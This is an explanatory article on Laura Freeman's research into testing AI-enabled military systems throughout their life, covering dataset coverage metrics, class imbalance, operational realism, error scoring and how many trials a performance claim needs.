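# Laura Freeman on Testing AI-Enabled Defense Systems Throughout Their Life

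## Why Freeman rejects a single acceptance test

Laura Freeman is a statistician at the Virginia Tech National Security Institute who studies how the US Department of Defense tests its weapons, sensors and command systems. In that field, testing means measuring how a system performs, and evaluation means judging what the measurements imply for a decision, usually whether to buy the system or send it to troops. Much of Freeman's recent work concerns AI-enabled systems, which are systems such as drones or sonars in which at least one component is an AI model. She and many co-authors argue that no single test before fielding can settle whether such a system works. In their view, testers have to examine the data, the model, the assembled system and its performance in the field, and keep testing for as long as the system is in use.

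Freeman came to AI from reliability statistics. Her curriculum vitae (Freeman, 2022) lists a first degree in aerospace engineering and a 2010 doctorate in statistics, both from Virginia Tech. Her doctoral thesis was on reliability data from designed experiments. From 2010 to 2019 she worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon. There she built a team of statisticians, psychologists and engineers, and worked on tests of missile defenses, undersea warfare systems and the F-35 fighter. In 2018 she was acting senior technical adviser to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing across the Defense Department. She reviewed test strategies, plans and reports for all the systems the office oversaw, according to her biography on the Defense Acquisition University's webinar page *DOT&E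 OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (DAU, 2024). She moved to Virginia Tech in 2019 and later became deputy director of the institute there (Virginia Tech, 2022).

### What comes before a fielding decision

A US weapon program normally goes through several kinds of test. The contractor runs its own tests. Developmental testing looks for faults during design and building and checks that the system meets its specifications. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. In operational testing, representative users operate the system on representative missions to show whether it works in its intended use. The results go to the official who decides on full-rate production or fielding, and the director of the operational test office reports separately to Congress.

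Freeman knows that nobody at the Pentagon relies on a single test. She is criticizing the assumption that the evidence is complete once the official has decided. She has a related complaint about the evidence that testers gather before that decision. In slides from her November 2024 talk, published by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2024), a Pentagon-funded network of universities, she objects that the department does not systematically collect or analyze a "whole body of evidence" from all phases of test. It therefore repeats some tests and leaves gaps elsewhere.

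### The argument, premise by premise

The plainest recent statement of the view comes from Freeman, Robert and Wojton, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, a paper for a June 2025 software workshop in Trondheim. Testing, they write, should be an ongoing activity and not a one-time "rite of passage" to production or fielding. Pieced together from that paper and from earlier work by Freeman's group, the argument has four premises:

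1. A model gets its behavior from training data; no engineer writes that behavior down as rules.
2. The same test can give different results on different runs.
3. A model can score well on average and still do badly in particular conditions.
4. The system and its surroundings change after the decision to field it.

The conclusion is that no single acceptance test can clear the system for its whole service life.

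The group's main source on learned behavior is *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a literature review with Freeman as the last of five authors. In ordinary software a person turns requirements into decision logic, whereas in machine learning an algorithm extracts the logic from patterns in a dataset, and people find the result hard to read. A tester cannot check it line by line against a requirement, and often has no reliable way to know the correct output for new inputs. The tester does have a record of how the model performed on the inputs tried, but how far those results extend to other inputs is a statistical question. This is a good reason to test the data along with the model, but it doesn't by itself justify retesting later, because one good test would be enough if neither the model nor its environment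 ever changed.

Varying outputs alone add little to the case against a single acceptance test. Freeman and colleagues point out that a repeated test may come out differently if the model uses randomness, as a language model does when it samples its words, or keeps a memory of earlier inputs. An image classifier with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, but its training can introduce variation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to allow for the possibility that identical training inputs yield different models on different training runs. A test team could address both kinds of variation before fielding by running more trials and reporting the uncertainty. Variation is a reason for later testing only when someone retrains the model, because the old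 results may not hold for the new version.

Freeman and colleagues point out that a model can do well on average and poorly in conditions that its training data under-represent, and they want testers to analyze outputs across subgroups and scenarios. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a drone's detector faces 10,000 test images, 200 of them foggy, and gets 99% of the clear images right but only 40% of the foggy ones. That makes 9,702 plus 80 correct answers, or 97.8% overall, which would pass a requirement of, say, 95%. On a coast where half the scenes are foggy, the same model's expected score would be (0.5 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.40), or 69.5%. With a separate figure for fog, the test team could have predicted the drop from a weather almanac without running a new test.

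The acceptance test would not be enough if the detector had to work in snow and no one had tested it there. It would also fall short if the detector got a new camera, its model was retrained or an enemy learned what it misses. Each of these changes either takes the system outside the conditions that the test covered or replaces what the test team accepted. The conclusion does seem to follow, but of the four premises, only the one about change rules out relying on a single test. The other three explain why change is so damaging to old evidence about a learned model, since no one can work out how the model will behave in new conditions by reading it.

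The argument therefore also applies to other systems that change after fielding, such as a radar that receives software updates. In the implementation plan for its testing strategy, DOT&E (2023) groups AI with software-reliant systems as weapon systems "built to change over time". Amy Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers in 2025 that the systems now under test "evolve rapidly, even after fielding", and she listed software and cyber threats alongside AI.

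How much retesting the argument justifies depends on the system. The case is nearly conclusive for a model that keeps learning in the field, because the version that passed the test is soon replaced. It is almost as strong for a model that its developers retrain every few months or one that faces an adapting opponent. For a frozen model in steady surroundings, such as an inspection camera over a depot workbench, one thorough test might be enough for years, provided someone checks that the surroundings stay steady. That check is a form of monitoring, though it takes little effort. Freeman and colleagues do not sort systems this way. They recommend monitoring after fielding and periodic audits in general terms, reserve real-time dashboards for mission- and safety-critical uses, and do not specify intervals.

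They also say little about cost, the obvious practical objection to testing that never ends. The other half of their paper offers a partial answer. They say generative AI can draft test cases from requirements and past defects, build simulated scenarios, and search logs for signs of failure. If so, repeated testing gets cheaper. They cite studies of such tools but report no experiment of their own, and in their abstract they describe *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* as a position paper.

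### From a 2020 article to Pentagon rules

Freeman's earlier language was closer to that of certification. *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (Freeman, 2020) is a short article she wrote alone for the March 2020 issue of a systems engineering magazine, an issue summarized in SERC's *INCOSE INSIGHT* (2020). In the abstract, she sets the goal of "AI assurance", which she defines as certifying that algorithms work as intended and are free of vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental. She wants decisions that are "testable, repeatable, and auditable", and presents testing as the process that provides this assurance. She also writes that embedded AI "exacerbates" challenges, which implies that testers already faced them.

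Five years later Freeman, Robert and Wojton call for continuous assessment "rather than one-time certification", with monitoring in operation, automated retesting when developers update a model, and periodic revalidation. They cite a 2021 framework for testing teams of autonomous agents, by Erin Lanus, Freeman and others, so the idea was in the group's work well before the generative AI boom.

People outside the group held this view too. In the talk *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pinelis (2021), the test chief of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called for adaptive testing across the "cradle-to-grave" life of a system. Pinelis's center and the operational test office were already drawing up a joint roadmap with that as its first item. Freeman's name is on the second slide, but Pinelis gave the talk. It is safer to call Freeman a leading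 advocate of a view that Pentagon testers had come to share than its inventor.

The view became official strategy in April 2023. In its implementation plan, DOT&E wrote that AI had accelerated the need to re-engineer testing "to enable continuous assessment even while fielded", and it scheduled a manual on AI-enabled systems to be drafted that fiscal year and finalized the next. By then, Freeman's team was working under contract to DOT&E. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman and Kerr (2023) describe a first year in which researchers from ten organizations aligned their projects with the plan. They also held a two-day workshop with DOT&E on replacing the written master test plan with a linked digital model, and they converted a sanitized plan for a radar to show that it could be done. Such models make continued testing more practical because a test team can revise them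 far more easily than a long document as the system changes.

The following year, the team reviewed and edited six policy documents for the office, Freeman and Kerr (2024) report in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*. The office issued the same number that December: the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and, as DOT&E recounts, five accompanying manuals. Under the manual on AI-enabled systems, operational testing "must extend into operations and sustainment". Some of the manual closely resembles the 2023 best-practices review, including the contrast between hand-coded and learned logic. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the department judged its procedures for them immature. The 2025 paper's argument for continuous testing therefore concerns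 an area that the manual had not covered.

The Department of Defense covers developmental testing in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and in a later guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), which recommends continuous testing, among other methods.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the team's findings and the operational test office's endorsement are not independent. The office paid for much of the research and also wrote the strategy and the rules. SERC's profile page *Laura Freeman* describes her as its point person for work with the office, and when the new rules came out she was on a rotation there as senior adviser for strategy and policy. Douglas Schmidt, the director who approved the AI manual, took part in the webinar behind the 2025 paper. These ties don't make the argument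 wrong, and the contract reports carry the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

Most of the work has several authors, often with Freeman as the senior one, and its results belong to the teams. The 2025 paper's acknowledgments say that OpenAI's Deep Research tool helped produce the first draft from the webinar transcript, and that the three authors then revised it thoroughly and took responsibility for the content. The paper is therefore good evidence of a position they were willing to sign, but weaker evidence of how Freeman herself would word any given sentence.

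### What carries over from older practice

Freeman has kept the methods she trained in. The oldest is the designed experiment, in which testers choose conditions in advance and vary several together so that the analysis can separate their effects. Three factors at two levels each, such as near or far, day or night, and open or cluttered ground, give eight combinations. Testing all eight lets the analyst see whether darkness reduces performance only at long range. A test that changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point will miss that. Freeman used such designs on submarine sonar at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the group later used similar thinking to measure how well a dataset covers combinations of conditions.

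Several software-testing techniques also still apply. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two that help when the correct output isn't known. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and checks that the output behaves accordingly. For example, the system should still classify a photograph of a truck as a truck after the image is slightly dimmed. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same job and investigates any disagreement. One team in their review compared three deep learning frameworks this way, using 30 models and 11 datasets, and found more than 100 inconsistencies. Differential testing can't detect a mistake that all the systems make, because their outputs will agree.

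Both techniques depend on people who know the subject. Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard strong domain knowledge as critical to deciding which changes to an image should not matter. Freeman, Robert and Wojton similarly want domain experts and end users involved when testers design the test, and test experts involved early in the model's development.

Testers also still test parts before the whole, and the 2023 review follows that order. At the component stage, they evaluate the trained model by itself, along with its data. At the integration and deployment stage, they evaluate the complete system, which includes the model, sensors, conventional software and other components. After deployment, they check that the system still performs as intended, and developers repair or retrain it when it does not. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a good deal of research on the component stage and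 much less on the other two.

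## Testing the data and the trained model

Testers can examine an AI model and its data before anyone builds the model into a drone or a sonar. Freeman's team gives the data as much attention as the model. Two models with the same design and settings perform differently if developers train them on different images. The test images matter too, because a score doesn't measure how the model performs in conditions that none of those images show.

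Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, write that data can mislead a tester if it is biased, out of date or cut off from its original setting. Suppose the training and test images both predate an enemy's new camouflage. The model could pass with an excellent score and then miss repainted vehicles. Correct labels are also scarce, since human labeling is expensive and often no other system can supply them. Lanus and Freeman add that a model's requirements are often only implicit in its training data. Developers collect a great deal of data and hope that it includes every condition that matters.

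### How class imbalance distorts a score

In *Investigating the Robustness of Artificial Intelligent Algorithms with Mixture Experiments*, Lian, Freeman and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of making some classes much rarer than others in the training data. They used a design that engineers use for blends, in which the ingredients' proportions must add up to one. The ingredients were three classes of gene-expression data. In three of the seven training mixes, one class made up 98% of the examples. In three more, two classes made up 49.5% each, and the last mix was even. The team tested each mix on two datasets with both a convolutional neural network and XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many decision trees. That gave 28 runs, and the team repeated each one three times.

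They did all this for three kinds of test set: one with an even mix of classes, one with the same mix as the training data, and one with that mix reversed so that common classes became rare. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the classes. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every member of a class above every non-member, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Even training data generally gave the best mean AUC on all three kinds of test set. The regression equations that Lian and colleagues fitted to their results also show how far the test set can flatter a model. For the neural network on one of the two datasets, the equations give these values:

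| Training data | Test set with the same mix | Test set with an even mix | Test set with a reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% from the third class | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Even mix | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A tester who drew test data from the same lopsided source as the training data would see a perfect score, and the score would fall to 0.74 if the common class became rare. The model with even training data scores about the same everywhere. (Its first two values describe the same set-up, so the gap of 0.02 gives an idea of the error in the equations.)

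Even training data did not always score higher. On the even test set, the lopsided training data scored 0.86 and the even data 0.81, apparently because the third class was the most informative. For XGBoost on the same dataset, the equations give 0.95 for even training data and 0.85 for lopsided. The study covers two similar biological datasets, so its numbers won't carry over to drone imagery, though its warning about test sets probably will.

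Counting the examples in each class can also miss a gap inside a class. A dataset might contain a thousand examples of trucks but only five in snow. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) deals with this kind of imbalance, confined to part of the rarer class. In the paper, the best-performing method, SE, outperformed its competitors once the imbalance passed about five to one, and its lead grew as the imbalance got worse.

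### Measuring what a dataset covers

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied a software testing technique to datasets to find such gaps. Most software failures come from interactions among a few inputs, so testers can find most faults by trying every combination of two or three settings rather than every combination of all of them.

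The tester first picks some factors, such as terrain and time of day, and lists the values that each can take. Let Uₜ be the set of all valid combinations of t values from different factors, and let Dₜ be those that appear in dataset D. Combinatorial coverage is the share that appears:

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Set difference combinatorial coverage compares two datasets. It is the share of the combinations in dataset A that dataset B lacks:

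SDCCₜ(A \ B) = |Aₜ \ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

For example, three biomes (forest, desert and snow), two times of day and two camera angles give 3 × 2 pairs of biome and time, 3 × 2 of biome and angle, and 2 × 2 of time and angle, or 16 in all. Training data that includes everything except snow contains 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 pairs, which is 75% coverage. If the operational data contains all 16 pairs, the four with snow are missing from the training data, so the set difference is 4/16, or 25%. In the other direction it is zero, since the operational data contains every pair in the training data.

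In the same example, adding just two snow images, one taken by day from overhead and one at night from a slant, raises coverage to 100%. Two images are too few to make a detector trustworthy in snow. Coverage measures only whether a combination is present, and Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that how often it appears also affects what a model learns. The team has begun to measure frequency as well. Freeman and Kerr report that frequency may be correlated with performance, more strongly when the data is more imbalanced. They suspect that the differences disappear once a model has enough examples of each group, but they have not found that threshold.

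Combinations matter because a model can learn the wrong association when some are missing from its training data. In their slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. The training data lacked pictures of huskies in snow and wolves in town. Counting huskies, wolves and snowy scenes separately would not have revealed the gap.

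The team's Python package, Coverage of Data Explorer (CODEX), calculates both measures and lists the missing combinations. It can also build balanced datasets, plot performance for each combination and suggest which images to label next. The code began as research prototypes for Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing imagery with AI. The operational test office's cyber assessment program paid for much of CODEX's development. NIST includes exercises with CODEX in its project on combinatorial testing of AI.

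### Whether coverage predicts errors

The team's first case was a model that finds aircraft in images of California. Slides published by SERC (2020) describe about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north. A model trained on the southern images did markedly worse in the north, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south. Lanus and colleagues report that the southern images contained 88% of the northern pairs, while the northern images contained 98% of the southern ones. The smaller dataset had better coverage, so size alone can't explain the result, though this is only one comparison between two regions.

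Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a paper with the same title as the slides. They trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They gave each image four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a map that another neural network had learned from the upright images. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of values was missing from the upright data.

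| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Test pairs new to the model | Training pairs missing from the test set | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle the network did worse on the uncovered images, so coverage did identify harder cases. But the covered images were not safe either. At 90° the network got only 21% of them right, and they made up more than two-thirds of the test set. The share of new pairs did not rise steadily as accuracy fell. The share of training pairs missing from the test set did, though one would not expect those pairs to matter. The correlation also disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map region, the only one of the four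 factors that changed much with rotation. Coverage therefore predicted the errors only because the team had included a factor sensitive to rotation, which caused them.

Results also vary by dataset. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to fix this by replacing the original features with learned ones that separate the classes. Across six public datasets and three combination sizes, at least one set of learned features distinguished correct from incorrect predictions better than the original features in 10 of 18 comparisons. There was no difference in five comparisons, and the learned features did worse in the other three, all on a rice dataset.

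Cody and Freeman measured how many of the training combinations were missing from the correctly classified test data and how many were missing from the misclassified test data. An accurate model makes few errors, so its misclassified group is small and will lack more combinations for that reason alone. This could account for part of the difference between the two groups, and also for the finding that the measure worked better for more accurate models.

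Testers can also use coverage more modestly, to decide which data to collect. In the California case, retraining the model with a few target images chosen by set difference gave higher accuracy than retraining it with the same number chosen at random. With the digits, Cody and colleagues found that adding only the uncovered images to a random sample gave worse results, while sampling more widely from the regions around those images helped. A test team would probably do best to use coverage to choose where to collect data, then collect both ordinary and unusual examples there.

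### Finding the conditions that matter

A model's operating envelope is the range of conditions within which evidence shows that it performs acceptably. The team estimates it from the combinations in the training data, but this works only if the factors affect performance. Including irrelevant factors creates false gaps, and omitting important ones hides real gaps. The team's experiment for choosing them, systematic inclusion/exclusion, has five steps, which Freeman and Kerr set out as follows:

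1. Build a universal test set in which every condition, or combination of conditions, appears about equally often. For each condition, split the set into images that have it and images that don't.
2. Build one training set for each condition, leaving that condition out, and a baseline set that leaves nothing out. Keep all the training sets the same size.
3. Train a new model on each set, using the same architecture and settings.
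4. Test each model on both parts of the split for its missing condition, and test the baseline model on the whole test set.
5. Use a statistical analysis to judge whether leaving a condition out of the training data changed performance on images that have it.

If detectors trained without snowy images do much worse on snowy images but no worse on other images, biome belongs in the envelope. The training sets should be the same size, since a model might otherwise do worse only because it had less data.

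The team first used the method on restricted radar imagery for Project Maven, then repeated it on RarePlanes, a public set of satellite images with labeled aircraft. They trained 31 small object detectors of a type called YOLOv8-nano. The five factors were image resolution, biome, hour of day, season and the camera's maximum angle away from straight down. They also added a random label as a control. The three measures were precision (the share of detections that are correct), recall (the share of real aircraft that the model finds) and F1, which combines the two. Lanus and colleagues give these p-values, where a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference:

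| Factor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 | 0.0218 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 | 0.0627 |
| Camera angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 | 0.3729 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, biome, hour and resolution had a significant effect on all three measures, season had one only on recall, and camera angle had none. The random control had no significant effect (p = 0.42, 0.90 and 0.71), which suggests that withholding a random slice of the data is not enough to produce the result.

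The table holds 15 tests, though, and a strict correction for that number would lower the significance threshold to about 0.003. Only biome and hour of day would pass, so the season result looks fragile. P-values also don't measure the size of an effect, so a test team would still need to know how many aircraft the detector misses in an unfamiliar biome. The camera angle result applies only to this detector and the angles in this dataset, so it doesn't justify ignoring camera angle on a low-flying drone.

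The number of models this method requires grows quickly. With ten factors of five values each, a team would need 50 models to leave out each value in turn, 1,125 to leave out each pair, and 15,000 to leave out each group of three. Freeman and Kerr call the number intractable and suggest leaving out several conditions at once, using compact designs from combinatorial testing. But if snow and night are always left out together, the team can't tell which omission hurt the model's performance. The method also requires retraining the model, which a government that buys a finished product often can't do.

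Once testers know a model's envelope, it can help people decide where to use the model. The team's slides give the example of a customer who has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. If the training data covers the Arctic conditions well enough, the customer uses the model. If another model has better coverage, the customer picks that one. If the data lacks only some combinations of conditions, people can supervise the model more closely in those conditions while developers collect the missing data.

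### Testing without a known right answer

Coverage can show which inputs to try, but testers still need a way to tell whether the outputs are correct. When labels don't exist, they can again use metamorphic testing, which compares outputs before and after a change to the input, or differential testing, which compares several models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave several steering models the same road images and flagged any image on which one model's output differed from the others'.

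Neither method proves that a model is correct. A model that labels every image a truck will pass a metamorphic test that only dims the images. Differential testing needs at least two comparable models, which a buyer of a unique military system may not have. One team in the review combined metamorphic testing with fuzzing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and found critical errors in a self-driving system's obstacle detection.

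Tests can be generated in many ways, so a team needs a measure of when it has tested enough. For ordinary software, testers check how much of the code their tests have run. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, note that life-critical aviation software must meet a strict standard for this code coverage. They argue that code coverage doesn't suit neural networks, where the input is what matters, and that even perfect coverage doesn't show much about how a network responds to rare inputs.

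Researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons, or small computing units, that a set of tests activates. They hoped that activating every neuron would be like running every line of code. But a line of code does a definite job, while activating a neuron once exercises few of the many calculations it takes part in. Later studies found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and the adequacy of a test set, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Some tests that researchers generated to raise neuron coverage were also unrealistic.

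In a 2019 critique, Li and others said that such coverage did not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues claim to have refuted this with the rotated digits. They do show a correlation, but for four chosen properties of the images, while Li's team studied activity inside the network. Cody's result is better read as a case for measuring the data instead of the neurons.

Another alternative, surprise adequacy, measures how much test inputs differ from the training data in the network's internal representation. It depends on the network's design and takes a lot of computing on large datasets. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also object that comparing test data with training data leaves out the environment where people will use the model. This objection applies to their own team's set difference measure too. A tester can compare either dataset with operational data, as the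 team did in California, but only after someone has collected that data.

### Conditions that nobody labeled

The main objection to combinatorial coverage is that it includes only the conditions that someone thought to label. If dust on the lens causes errors and no one recorded dust, the detector can fail even when the dataset has 100% coverage. Lanus and Freeman concede that testers may not know in advance which conditions affect a model, and that even the conditions in a single image can be hard to describe. The inclusion/exclusion experiment partly addresses the objection by testing whether the labeled factors matter, but it can't be used to find a factor that no one labeled.

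The other answer is to let software find the factors. The learned map in the digits experiment did this. So did the learned features in the study of six datasets, but they relied on correct class labels, which a fielded system doesn't have for new inputs. Outside the team, Swaroopa Dola and co-authors apply combinatorial testing to the internal variables of a generative model, which then produces varied and rare test images. They report more diverse tests than earlier methods produced. The software library DataEval looks for images with too few close neighbors in a learned representation. By default it flags a fixed 1% of the images, so it can rank the sparse spots in a dataset but can't show that the dataset is sufficient. It also can't flag a condition that is missing from the dataset altogether.

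Gaps in learned features are harder for a data collection team to act on. If the gap is described as "region 17 is sparse" rather than "no snow at night", someone first has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. For critical systems it seems sensible to use both kinds of factor. Continuous quantities such as brightness also have to be put into bins, and the choice of bins changes the score. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) avoid bins by checking whether each point has enough similar examples, with an approximate method for data that has many attributes.

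The approach is even harder to apply to language models. Freeman and Kerr listed them as future work in 2024, and Lanus and Freeman discussed generative AI in their 2025 paper only as a harder case for testing. Part of the method should still work, since a tester could label prompts by language, subject, length and task, and then check which pairs of labels a test set lacks. Comparing those prompts with the training data is much harder, because the training text is vast and buyers seldom have access to it. A test team also couldn't retrain a large language model dozens of times to see which conditions matter, though it might manage this for a small model or for the last stage of training on a specialized dataset.

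Scoring the answers is difficult too. Lanus and Freeman point out that a task such as translation may have no single correct answer. A language model's output can also vary from run to run. Even a set of prompts with complete coverage would therefore need several trials of each prompt and a rule for deciding which answers are acceptable.

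## Testing the whole system under operational conditions

A model that has passed its own tests still has to work inside a drone or a command post, with soldiers using it and an enemy trying to defeat it. Operational realism is how closely a test reproduces the real users, mission, surroundings and adversary. Many weapon programs add most of this realism late, during operational testing, when a design is expensive to change. To introduce some of it much earlier, Freeman and colleagues suggest showing operators AI-generated mock-ups of an interface before the real one exists and simulating missions during development. They also want a red team, testers who play the attacker, to try to fool the model with crafted images or prompts.

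Early tests have to use stand-ins, and it is hard to know how well success with a stand-in predicts success with the real system. *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation* (Wach, Krometis and colleagues, including Freeman, 2022) addresses this problem using Silverfish, an imaginary network of munitions that guards a piece of ground while a drone watches for intruders. The team ran the same object detector on two real drones, side by side and facing the same street. A cheap drone with a 5-megapixel camera stood in for the prototype, and one with a 21-megapixel camera stood in for the production model. Passing cars stood in for the attackers, though the cars weren't trying to hide. The team proposes to connect such tests in a Bayesian network, in which the probability that the later system succeeds depends on how the earlier one did. But the article gives no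 detection rates, and the team calls its dataset small, so a reader can't tell how far a success on the cheap drone should raise confidence in the expensive one.

### Faults that appear after the model passes

Before fielding a trained model, developers often have to convert it to a format that the target computer can run, and they may compress it by storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a small device. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a study of 304 deployment faults that developers had discussed on Stack Overflow and GitHub. Of these, 185 (61%) arose in conversion or integration, and conversion alone accounted for about 48% of the total. The most common trigger of conversion faults was an operation that the conversion process didn't support. Because the study includes only faults that someone noticed and asked about, it doesn't measure how often deployments fail, and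 it probably undercounts faults that cause no crash.

Those less obvious faults are the greater worry for testers, since someone will fix a model that won't load before it flies. A compressed model may give slightly different answers, run more slowly or use more memory. Some difference from the original is normal and doesn't prove a fault, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that quality guarantees from the component stage do not necessarily carry over. A test team would do well to rerun the model's tests on the converted version, on the real hardware, and examine the cases where the two versions disagree. Inputs can also change, as when a detector trained on clean image files receives video frames of a different size. Developers can add a step that converts the frames to the expected form, but that step also needs testing.

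The sensor can also affect how well a system performs. Freeman and Kerr describe a software testbed that combines a simulated lens and camera with an image classifier. When the researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the picture, or halved or doubled the resolution, the performance of the "intelligent component" changed. They have not yet calibrated the testbed against a real sensor, so the results show that such effects occur but not how large they would be with a real one.

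The system also includes its operators. In another study from the same program, researchers traced how a drone's operator could lose the ability to switch off the AI safely, for example through electronic attack, deceived sensors or a broken communications link. A test of the model alone would include none of these. Operators can also change the result when there is no enemy. For example, if a detector flags 95% of vehicles but raises so many false alarms that its operator dismisses one real alert in five, the two together find only 76% of the vehicles (0.95 × 0.8).

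### Scoring a mistake by its consequences

The 76% is closer to what a commander needs to know than the 95%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adopt a distinction between learner-focused metrics, which measure how well a model has learned, and application-centric metrics, which measure whether it can operate safely and reliably where people will use it. They class the usual metrics, such as accuracy, as learner-focused and say that application-centric ones are lacking. That seems too strong for defense, where testers can already count completed missions or time how long a crew takes to find a target, but connecting a model's errors to those outcomes is harder.

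Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, offer a partial solution. They arrange the labels in a tree and give partial credit for a wrong label that is close to the right one. Each branch has a weight, and the weights along any path from the root to the bottom add up to 1. Let R be the total weight of the branches that the paths to the true and predicted labels share, and P the total weight of the branches that lie on only one of the two paths. One of their scores is then:

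(R − P + 2) / 3

Suppose the tree first splits into military and civilian vehicles. Military vehicles then split into tanks and missile launchers, and civilian ones into buses and trucks. For a picture of a tank, the score depends on how the tester divides the weight between the upper and lower branches:

| Predicted label | Upper 0.9, lower 0.1 | Upper 0.5, lower 0.5 | Upper 0.1, lower 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
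| Tank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Military vehicle | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Missile launcher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose two detectors each mislabel 10 tanks in 100, one as missile launchers and the other as buses. Both are 90% accurate. If most of the weight is on the upper branches, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.90. If most of it is on the lower branches, the first scores only 0.91 and the second still scores 0.90.

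Lanus and colleagues tried their scores on invented sets of predictions, not on trained models. A "cautious" set used labels that were too general and an "aggressive" set used labels that were too specific, and both had the same ordinary F1 score of 0.18. Under one version of the new score, the cautious set scored 0.89 and the aggressive set 0.74 when the weight increased toward the bottom of the tree. When the weight decreased toward the bottom, they scored 0.96 and 0.98. Under another version, with the weight toward the bottom, a set designed to be as wrong as possible scored 0.77, while the cautious set scored only 0.62. The team concludes that testers must design the trees carefully, and it still has to validate the method on real data.

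Military use raises another problem, because all of these scores penalize confusing two labels at the bottom of the tree equally in both directions. Calling a bus a tank gets the same penalty as calling a tank a bus, although the first mistake could kill the passengers. A table with a separate penalty for each mismatched pair of true and predicted labels would fix this, but people would have to agree on 12 penalties for just four labels.

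How testers present errors can also affect decision-makers' choices. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023), a report on research that Freeman led, describes a small pilot in which people chose an image classifier for a particular use. They picked the right one more often with a display called a mistake structure matrix than with a map of the data. Participants said they had relied on the numerical metrics, but these were identical for both displays.

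### How many trials a claim needs

A test gives only an estimate of performance, whatever the metric. Uncertainty quantification means stating numerically how far a performance estimate or a prediction could be wrong. Testers become less uncertain about how well the system performs as they run more trials. The confidence that a model attaches to a single answer, however, is an output of the system, so testers have to check it as they would any other output.

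Freeman and colleagues call for confidence bounds on performance and give the example of verifying that a vehicle's perception model detects 99.9% of obstacles in varied conditions. They don't say how many trials this would take. If the trials are independent and the true detection rate is p, the chance of n detections without a miss is pⁿ. To claim at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, the tester needs a clean run so long that a detector with a rate of exactly 99.9% would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

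0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That requires 2,995 trials without a miss. If the test plan allows one miss, the number rises to about 4,740. Even a detector with a true detection rate of 99.95%, which misses half as often as the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss.

Testing "in varied conditions" requires many more trials. Spreading 2,995 trials over day, night, clear weather and fog supports a claim only about that mixture. To show 99.9% separately in each of eight combinations of conditions, a team would need 23,960 clean trials. For 95% confidence that all eight claims hold at once, a standard correction raises the total to about 40,600. Freeman and Kerr report that facilities for testing electronic warfare systems typically complete only a couple of thousand runs in a test lasting a few weeks.

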